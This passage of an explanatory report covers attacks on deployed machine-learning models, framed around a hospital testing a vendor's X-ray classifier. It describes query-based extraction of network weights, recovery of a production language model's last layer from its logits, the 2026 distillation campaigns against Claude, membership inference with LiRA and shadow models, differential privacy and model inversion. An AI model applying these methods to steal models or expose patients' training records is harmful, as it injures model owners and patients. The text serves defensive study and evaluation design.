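When the model has many inputs, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along each input in turn. The changes are proportional to the neuron's weights. The attacker can't tell directly from a kink which side the neuron is active on, and must work that out separately. After doing this for every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can treat that layer as known and move on to the next.

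Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical version, for networks with one hidden layer that return very precise logits. They also proved that some networks are infeasible to copy. A network can return zero everywhere except in a tiny region of its inputs, which the attacker may have to find by guessing. If the region depends on four pixels with 256 possible values each, finding it could take about 256⁴, or 4 billion, queries. It's hard to confirm that a copy is equivalent, since nobody can try every input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which extended the method to deeper networks, compared the copy and the original on a billion inputs.

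If the model returns only labels, the attacker can't see the slope of its output. But the boundary between two labels also bends where a neuron switches on or off, and these bends contain similar information. Locating them precisely takes an enormous number of queries.

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Their networks recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Those with four hidden layers had about 13,500 weights and biases and took 5.3 billion queries each to extract, or about two months at 1,000 queries a second. Those with six took 106 billion, or more than three years at the same rate. The copies gave the same label as the original on 98.5% to 100% of inputs,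 but these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

The other recent advance is in copying convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, as the X-ray classifier does. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered the filters of LeNet-5, an old digit-recognition network, from the labels for 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used raw outputs needed 164 million queries.

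Query counts may grow much faster in deeper networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that some neurons are almost always active, so they rarely cause a bend. Catching one as it switches gets exponentially harder with depth, and a single such neuron can stall the attack. The paper proposes recovering these neurons indirectly, from bends caused by the next layer. Ito and colleagues found no always-active neurons in their four small networks, so their extraction didn't test the method on any.

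These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, including meaningless noise, and that the model calculates with high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out these attacks on its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit numbers. DenseNet-121 has many more layers than any network that researchers have extracted this way, so exact extraction through queries currently poses little risk to the X-ray vendor.

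### The last layer of a language model

Nobody has extracted a full commercial language model from its answers, but researchers have recovered one layer. For each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, a language model calculates a logit. There may be 100,000 of these, and the model calculates them all from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The length of this list is the hidden width. In Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, 4,096 internal numbers produce 32,000 logits. If *h* is the list of internal numbers and *W* contains the weights of the last layer, the logits are

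*z* = *Wh*.

This leaves a pattern in the logits. For example, a model with only three tokens and a hidden width of two might turn its internal numbers *a* and *b* into the logits *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The third logit is the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt. An observer who plotted the logits in three dimensions would see that they lie on a plane, and could conclude that the hidden width is two. In the same way, Llama's 32,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

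Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack:

1. The attacker sends more prompts than the hidden width is likely to be, and collects the logits for each prompt as one column of a large table, *Q*. Every column is *W* times some list of internal numbers.
2. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits *Q* into independent directions and gives the size of each one, known as its singular value.
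3. The number of directions with a substantial size is the hidden width. Rounding errors leave tiny values in the remaining directions, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop.
4. These directions, scaled by their sizes, equal *WG*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix.

The last step recovers *W* only up to a linear transformation. A model with last layer *WG* and internal numbers *G*⁻¹*h* would produce the same logits, so the attacker can't tell the two apart.

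Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models. For five of them, their estimate was within one dimension of the stated width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fixed reference token. By repeating this, they could rebuild the full list of logits. OpenAI allowed the experiment and confirmed the widths.

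| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B it has 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, and no immediate practical use for what they had recovered. But the hidden width gives a competitor some idea of a model's overall size.

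The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough by itself, because a user who can still adjust the logits can recover each logit in about four queries by checking which token ranks highest. A year later, in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) still considered complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

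An evaluator who can see all the logits doesn't need these tricks. Every token in an answer has its own full set of logits, so 42 answers of 100 tokens each would be enough for a model with a hidden width of 4,096. Almost any benchmark is longer than that. Full log-probabilities work nearly as well, because they differ from the logits only by one constant per token. An owner who gives this access should assume that the evaluator can work out the last layer.

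The X-ray classifier doesn't have this weakness. It calculates 14 logits from 1,024 internal numbers, and the revealing pattern doesn't appear when a model has fewer outputs than internal numbers.

### Distillation

Competitors can copy a language model's abilities without its weights by using distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

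To distil a classifier, the attacker collects the teacher's probabilities for a set of images and trains the student to give similar ones. Probabilities give the student more information than labels, because a pneumonia probability of 0.55 indicates a borderline image and 0.99 a clear one, while both would get the same label. To distil a language model, the attacker collects prompts and the teacher's answers, and trains the student to write similar answers. Answers that include worked reasoning are particularly valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

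The student usually gains some of the teacher's abilities but does not become a faithful copy. Of the three goals, distillation is mostly aimed at task accuracy.

### The 2026 campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its language model, Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

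| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produced step-by-step training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it found that the companies had used resellers who spread the queries over many accounts. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, fewer than the 1,000 images in the hospital's test.

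Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", based mainly on technical data about the requests and accounts. Its post includes no reply from the companies. Other US developers described similar activity that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

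In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024 and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also named particular products, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they linked to "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post about protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a developer hides from users.

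### How much did distillation contribute?

The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. A large number of queries shows that a company wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved its models.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny share of the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training a large language model. They could matter much more in the later stages, when developers train on a smaller number of carefully chosen examples. Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected to its own models.

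The advisory also says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models that include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant newer versions. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

Just Security argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies, but accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much they gain from copying. It expects the benefit to vary with the ability a company wants to copy and how well it uses the data. It also addresses the charge of hypocrisy against US developers, who trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

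Distillation probably helped, especially with coding and tool use. MiniMax moved quickly to Anthropic's newer model, so it evidently found the data useful. But the public evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much distillation helped. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and only the accused companies could do that.

### Whether an ordinary test is enough

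The campaigns were much larger than any normal evaluation. Sixteen million exchanges would be 16,000 runs of a 1,000-question benchmark. Some of the other attacks need far fewer exchanges.

| Target | What the attacker saw | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic models | Probabilities | 41 on average | Same label on every input tried |
| Logistic models | Labels | About 2,050 on average | Boundary between yes and no |
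| Classifier for small pictures of ten kinds of object | Probabilities | 4,000 | 93.3% accuracy, against 95.8% for the original |
| Classifier for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object | Probabilities | About 130,000 | Correct answer in the top five 86.2% of the time, against 97.2% |
| OpenAI's ada | Top five log-probabilities | Under 20 million | Last layer, up to a linear transformation |
| LeNet-5 | Labels | 2.1 billion | Convolutional filters |
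| Digit classifier with about 13,500 weights and biases | Labels | 5.3 billion | Nearly all neurons |

The hospital's test has 1,000 images, and the FeTS challenge had 2,625 cases from 32 institutions. Standard test sets for small pictures are larger, with 10,000 images for the ten kinds of object in the table and 26,032 for house numbers. A test of this size is large enough for the first three rows of the table but far too small for the last three.

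The two picture classifiers come from Jagielski and colleagues, who needed very few queries to make accurate copies on the easier tasks. After 250 queries, their copy of the ten-object classifier was 88% accurate. A copy of a house-number classifier reached 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the original. But these copies also learned from tens of thousands of other unlabeled images. An attacker who had only the 250 images would do much worse.

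On the harder task, with 1,000 kinds of object, training on the original model's answers added little. Jagielski and colleagues trained another model on the same images with ordinary public labels, and it had the correct answer in its top five 85.1% of the time, only about one percentage point less than the copy. Most of a copy's apparent success can therefore come from good training data.

A hospital is in a similar position. It probably has a large archive of chest X-rays to use as the unlabelled images, which makes copying easier. It also has its own diagnoses, so it could train a model without the vendor's answers. The 14 probabilities for each of 1,000 images might help it improve such a model, but are unlikely to give it a copy good enough to replace the product. Chest X-rays are harder to classify than small pictures of cats and lorries, and none of these experiments used them.

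The risk is higher if the vendor's product is a simple risk score, such as a logistic model that predicts readmission from 30 facts about a patient. The hospital could then recover the model from its unrounded probabilities for 31 suitable patients, without inventing any inputs. Testing a language model on a narrow task might also produce useful training data if the test yields several thousand worked solutions. Short replies would add little because the benchmark's owner already has the correct answers.

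In federated testing, a small limit on each site's queries gives less protection because sites can pool the model's answers. If 32 hospitals each test the X-ray program on 1,000 different images, together they have 32,000 sets of probabilities. A competitor could also collect answers by breaking into several hospitals' systems.

A hospital that has the container could run 100,000 archived X-rays through the model in less than three hours, at ten images a second, and train a student model on its outputs. It would have little reason to do this if it could read the weights from a file or memory. But if the vendor keeps the weights in an enclave at the hospital and doesn't limit the number of queries, distillation is the obvious way to copy the model.

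## Membership inference and differential privacy

Unlike reverse engineering and model extraction, which take the vendor's product, membership inference exposes the people whose records were used to train the model. Finding out that a record was in the training data can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained only on patients with a certain disease, perhaps to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease.

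The harm from membership inference on a chest X-ray model depends on where the training images came from. Learning that somebody was one of 100,000 patients at several large hospitals reveals little, but it reveals much more if all the images came from a tuberculosis clinic. Membership inference can also harm the vendor. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that checks its own customer records against a competitor's model to find the customers they share. A hospital could similarly discover that the vendor had trained on its scans without permission.

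An accurate prediction about a patient is a leak in this sense only if it depends on that patient's training record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) uses tuberculosis as an example. A model should predict a risk of tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It would be a leak if the model did so for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain because that patient's training record included tuberculosis.

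### The guessing game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and a guesser. In the version by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, it picks a record from the training set. On tails, it draws a new record from the same population.
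3. The guesser receives the record, including the correct answer, and can use the model.
4. The guesser says "in" or "out".

The true-positive rate is the share of training records (members) that the guesser labels "in", and the false-positive rate is the share of other records (non-members) that it labels "in". Yeom and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the guesser's advantage. A guesser that says "in" for 60% of members and 40% of non-members is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2. Members and non-members come from the same population, so the guesser can only tell them apart by using the model.

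The simplest strategy uses the model's loss, a measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and 0.6 gives 0.51. Loss is usually lower on training records than on other records, especially if the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks specific to those records. The guesser therefore says "in" when the loss is below a threshold.

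In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this test on a classifier for small pictures of ten kinds of object. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable. Some pictures are easy, so the model has low loss on them whether or not they were in its training data.

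### Shadow models and LiRA

An attacker can do better by training imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on similar data. Shokri and colleagues introduced this method. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so it can label the model's outputs "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. It then applies the classifier to the target model's outputs. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 shopping records, and 74% on Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge records, it was over 70%.

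Carlini and colleagues improved on this by working out what to expect for each record separately. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Get each shadow model's probability for the correct answer and convert it to a logit.
3. Fit one bell curve to the logits from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models.
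4. Find the target model's logit, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the X-ray program gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.993, or a logit of 5, on two different images. One image is unusual. Shadow models trained on it have an average logit of 4, and the others have an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is

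e^(−(5 − 4)²/2) / e^(−(5 − 2)²/2) = e⁴ ≈ 55,

which is strong evidence of membership. The other image is easy, with averages of 5.2 and 5.0. Its ratio is 0.98, which is no evidence at all. The loss test would treat both images the same.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images in the ten-object task, while the loss test identified almost none. The attack used 256 shadow models, which took only six minutes each to train, or about 26 hours in total. The same shadow models can be used to test every record, because each record is in the training data of half of them.

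The attacker doesn't need much expertise either. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave AI agents a written specification for four security tests on small clinical models, including a shadow-model attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, both well behind the current models, completed all 18 of their runs correctly. The runs cost a total of $12 for Claude and $8 for GPT-4.1.

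### Why false accusations matter so much

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anybody. They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

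False positives matter even more when few of the candidates are members. Suppose that 10 of the hospital's 1,000 test patients were in the vendor's training set, and the hospital runs an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It should expect to flag 0.5 members correctly and about one non-member wrongly. If π is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flagged patients who really are members is

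π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The table shows how this changes for 1,000 patients.

| Members | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 6 | 396 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 500 | 5% | 0.1% | 25 | 0.5 | 98% |

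Most published experiments resemble the last row, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that this balance makes LiRA look better than it is. They also object that researchers often attack badly overfitted models and set the threshold using the target's own training records, which a real attacker doesn't have.

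The LiRA attack identified 10.3% of training pictures in the ten-object task at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ordinary precautions against overfitting cut this to 2.7%. Transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data, cut it further to 0.5%. Neither measure reduced the model's test accuracy, which rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

Without the target's training records, the attacker also had trouble choosing a threshold. In one experiment, Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. If 1% of the candidates were members, about 67% of the flags were correct, but this figure varied widely between target models. A hospital couldn't safely treat a flag as proof that a particular patient's record was in the training data, though it might be a reason to investigate further.

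### What a hospital brings to the attack

Unlike many attackers, a hospital has thousands of suitable records, with diagnoses, to check for membership in the training data, and it already submits them to the model as part of the agreed test. It can run a basic version of LiRA on the returned probabilities without extra queries. It can also train good shadow models, because DenseNet-121 is public and the hospital has many chest X-rays in its archive.

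Some of the hospital's patients may well be in the training set, since the vendor might have licensed scans from the same hospital or from a nearby one that treated the same people. But membership inference is a test for a particular record. If the vendor trained on a patient's X-ray from 2019 and the hospital tests the model on one from 2026, the signal will probably be weaker.

Jebreel and Sánchez note that membership inference attacks using a model's internals, including its weights, do only marginally better than attacks using its outputs, because the loss on a record is the best single indicator of whether that record was in the training data. A vendor who keeps the model on its own server but returns exact probabilities therefore does little to prevent these attacks.

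Returning only labels makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. The hospital can guess "in" when the label is correct and "out" when it is wrong. If the program is right on 98% of its training images and 90% of other images, this guess is right 54% of the time in the coin-flip game. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger attack that adds noise to each record and checks how often the label changes. Training records tend to keep their labels under more noise.

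On the Texas hospital data, the simple guess was right 73.9% of the time and the noise attack 80.3%. An attack that used the model's full probabilities reached 84.0%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues then applied MemGuard, a defence that distorts the probabilities without changing the labels. The probability-based attack dropped to 50%, no better than random guessing, while the noise attack stayed at 80.3%.

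These were small, heavily overfitted models, and the figures are average accuracies. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks usually need many queries and struggle at low false-positive rates. On an image task, Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the probability-based attack. For 1,000 patients, that would be 2.5 million queries, which any sensible query budget would rule out. But a hospital with the container could run them in about three days at ten images a second.

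### Results on medical models

Removing names from the training data doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attacker compares whole records. *De-identification is not enough* describes an attack on a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The training notes contained no direct identifiers, yet the attacker had an advantage of 0.47. The attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Cutting the notes from 4,000 to 1,500 tokens lowered the advantage to 0.39 but also made the model worse at assigning codes.

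Membership inference has worked less well on other models. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant membership signal in EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next entries in a patient's health record. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports an AUC of 0.71 for an attack on an overfitted model that reads oncologists' notes. The researchers also tried to distil this model into a student, using notes from another source, and the attack on the student had an AUC of only 0.55. However, the student had failed to learn anything and gave nearly the same output for every note, so the lower AUC isn't evidence that distillation protects patients.

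A low average success rate for attacks can also hide serious leaks. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* measured the risk for each patient, since one patient often contributes several similar records. Attacks were almost always right about some patients, even when the average over all records was close to random guessing. Larger models had more of these highly exposed patients. The risk was also higher for under-represented groups, whether patients were grouped by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan.

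This fits the way LiRA works, because an unusual record changes a model more than a typical one does, which moves the "in" and "out" curves further apart. An average AUC of 0.55 for the X-ray classifier would suggest a low risk for most patients in the training data, but it wouldn't show that someone with a rare lung disease was safe.

### The dispute over language models

Membership inference works less well on large language models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text and often go through each text only once, so a single text leaves little trace. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing attacks often barely beat random guessing.

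Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why such results are unreliable. The tests used texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. A guesser can do well on such a test without using the model, since a text that discusses events in 2024 can't have been in data that ends in 2023. Topics and vocabulary also change over time. The guessing game avoids this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same population.

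A test on X-rays could go wrong in the same way. If the vendor's training images came from an old scanner and the hospital's other images came from a new one, an attack might appear to succeed only because it can tell the two scanners apart.

The weak results could mean that language models are hard to attack, or that researchers had used low-compute attacks with too few shadow models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and ran LiRA on them. LiRA clearly beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, with a training set matched to the model's size and a single pass through it. The AUC reached 0.75 for one model trained in a single pass over a smaller training set than usual. Repetition also made the models more vulnerable. Two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over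 all of it, raised the AUC for one model from 0.62 to 0.74. With ten passes over the full data, the AUC for another model reached 0.80.

For one model, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a pool of texts, half of which were members. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members. If only 1% of the pool had been members, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would make about 2.4% of the flagged texts members.

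The largest commercial models are far bigger than these, and hardly anyone could afford to train hundreds of shadow copies. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still describes the membership signal in large language models as difficult to isolate. A test party therefore has little chance of proving that a particular web page was in such a model's training data. The risk is greater if a vendor fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand patient letters in several passes.

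### Checking for contamination

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to use membership inference themselves, to check for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers. The model may have memorised them, and its score will then overstate its ability. The hospital has the same concern about its 1,000 X-rays, because the program will look better than it is if the vendor trained on some of them.

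A contract that banned membership inference outright would also ban this check, which would benefit a vendor that had trained on the benchmark. The evaluator needs to know only about the benchmark as a whole, not any single record, so it can combine weak signals from many questions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent attacks have moved to whole datasets for this reason.

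Suppose training on a question lowers the model's loss on it by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody could detect this from one question, but the average over 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03 standard deviations, so the evaluator would see a shift of roughly three standard errors.

The evaluator still needs other questions to compare the benchmark with, ideally unpublished ones by the same writers from the same period. Comparing a 2023 benchmark with questions from 2026 would repeat the mistake of treating a difference in dates as evidence of membership in the training data.

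The X-ray contract could let the hospital test its images as a set and report a single result, while prohibiting it from trying to identify individual members of the training set. The vendor could also compare hashes of the hospital's images with hashes of its training images. This would find exact copies without attacking the model. However, it would miss resized images, and the hospital would have to trust the vendor to do the comparison honestly.

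### Simulated attacks before release

The vendor can measure membership leakage better than anyone else because it knows which records it trained on. It can run LiRA on its model before sending it to any hospital. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the owner of training data could demand such a simulated attack and bar the use of any model that proves vulnerable.

A useful test needs many records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 non-members yield only one false flag, so the result depends heavily on chance, whereas 100,000 yield 100. The vendor should also group the images by patient and look at the most exposed patients as well as the average.

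A warning sign that takes less compute to check is a high ratio of average loss on new records to average loss on training records. In the experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez on the ten-object task, this ratio fell from 71 to 1.4 as LiRA's true-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 0.5%. But a low ratio doesn't prove that a model is safe. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training procedure that hardly overfitted but still let an attacker recover exact membership information.

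A simulated attack also can't rule out a better attack later. On Carlini and colleagues' picture classifier, the loss test found almost no leakage at a low false-positive rate, but LiRA, a stronger attack, identified one in twelve of the training pictures.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits all membership attacks, including those that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure, *A*. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Take any two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record, and any set of possible models, *Y*. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

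Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *Y*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *Y*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, including one record can't make any outcome much more likely. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference, and a larger ε allows it more influence. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit set by ε, and developers normally set it well below one divided by the number of training records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *Y* be all the models that would lead the guesser to say "in" for a certain patient. The left side is then the chance of saying "in" when the patient's record was in the training data, which is the true-positive rate. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

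TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The table gives the limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, leaving out the tiny δ.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

If ε = 1 and 10 of 1,000 patients were in the training data, the hospital could expect at most 3 correct flags for every 100 false ones. The patients it flagged could therefore plausibly deny having been in the training data.

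The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If ε is 1 for each image and a patient has five images in the training set, ε for that patient is 5, and the highest possible true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 15%. A medical vendor should therefore treat all of a patient's images as one record.

By the same arithmetic, ε for a benchmark of 1,000 images would be 1,000, which is effectively no limit. An evaluator checking for contamination may therefore be able to detect that the vendor trained on the benchmark, even though the evaluator can learn very little about any one patient.

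### Training with DP-SGD

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, describes DP-SGD as the most widely used method in its field. It changes the ordinary training loop, in which the developer repeatedly calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of training records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only the average, which is faster to compute.
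3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to *C*.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Repeat, keeping track of the total ε, which grows with every step.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. This is a bigger problem with small training sets, which have fewer records to average out the noise.

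Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers with DP-SGD, and could match the accuracy of ordinary models only with an ε above 100, which gives practically no privacy guarantee. They lost much less accuracy when they combined DP-SGD with transfer learning. The X-ray vendor could likewise start with a model trained on public images and use DP-SGD only for the private X-rays. The guarantee would then cover only the private X-rays.

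For language models, the best-known example is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. Google trained all 1 billion of its weights using DP-SGD throughout, with an ε of 2, and said it performs comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences.

### Is a large epsilon worth having?

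If the X-ray vendor can't get acceptable accuracy with an ε below 8, the formula gives no useful limit. Supporters of differential privacy reply that the formula describes the worst case. The usual calculation for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who knows every other training record and sees every update to the weights. A hospital sees only the finished model, so its attack should do much worse than the limit. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* cites several experiments that link the size of ε to the success of real attacks.

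The vendor could also get much of this practical benefit without DP-SGD. Jebreel and Sánchez cite studies in which ordinary precautions against overfitting reduced membership inference with less loss of accuracy. The case for DP-SGD is stronger for unusual patients. Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked only the outliers in their training data, and the only defences that worked were differential privacy and a very strong penalty on large weights. Both made the models noticeably less accurate.

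A large ε can therefore still be useful, particularly if the training data includes patients with rare diseases. But the evidence that it protects those patients has to come from simulated attacks on their records, and the vendor shouldn't advertise it as a mathematical guarantee. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* treats choosing ε as a policy decision, because someone has to decide how much diagnostic accuracy to give up for privacy.

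Differential privacy's guarantee to patients in the training data still applies if the model is stolen or distilled, although it does not protect the weights or the code. A thief with the weights and unlimited queries faces the same limit on membership inference as a hospital that sees only the probabilities for 1,000 images.

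## Model inversion and the extraction of training data

Model inversion and training-data extraction recover data the attacker doesn't have, such as a patient's genotype, a face or a page of text, whereas membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record being tested.

### Four attacks with overlapping names

Researchers use "model inversion" for several attacks. Wu and colleagues found that some papers treat membership inference as a kind of inversion, some call inversion "reconstruction", and some use "model inversion" for guessing one missing fact about a person. In computer vision, the term usually means rebuilding an image. The table separates the attacks by what they recover.

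| Attack | What the attacker recovers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A hidden fact about a known person | A patient's genotype, worked out from a drug dose |
| Class reconstruction | A typical member of one of the model's categories | A generic X-ray of pneumonia |
| Record reconstruction | One actual training record | A particular patient's X-ray |
| Training-data extraction | Text or images that a generative model memorised | A page of a novel, or a patient letter |

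A vendor that reads about a successful "inversion attack" should check whether the researchers recovered a particular patient's X-ray, which might cause harm, or only a generic picture of pneumonia, which would not.

### Guessing genes from a warfarin dose

The first well-known inversion study concerned warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, trained a linear regression model on 2,644 patients. It predicted the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. They then tried to run the inference in the other direction, from the dose to the genes:

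1. List every possible version of the patient that fits the known facts, with each genotype.
2. Run each version through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each version a weight, which is higher if the predicted dose is close to the real one and if the version's attributes are common in the population.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and pick the highest.

Suppose a patient takes 27 mg a week and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg. This example calculation for VKORC1 uses invented doses and population shares. The fit is e^(−*d*²/200), where *d* is the difference between the predicted and actual dose in milligrams.

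| Variant | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
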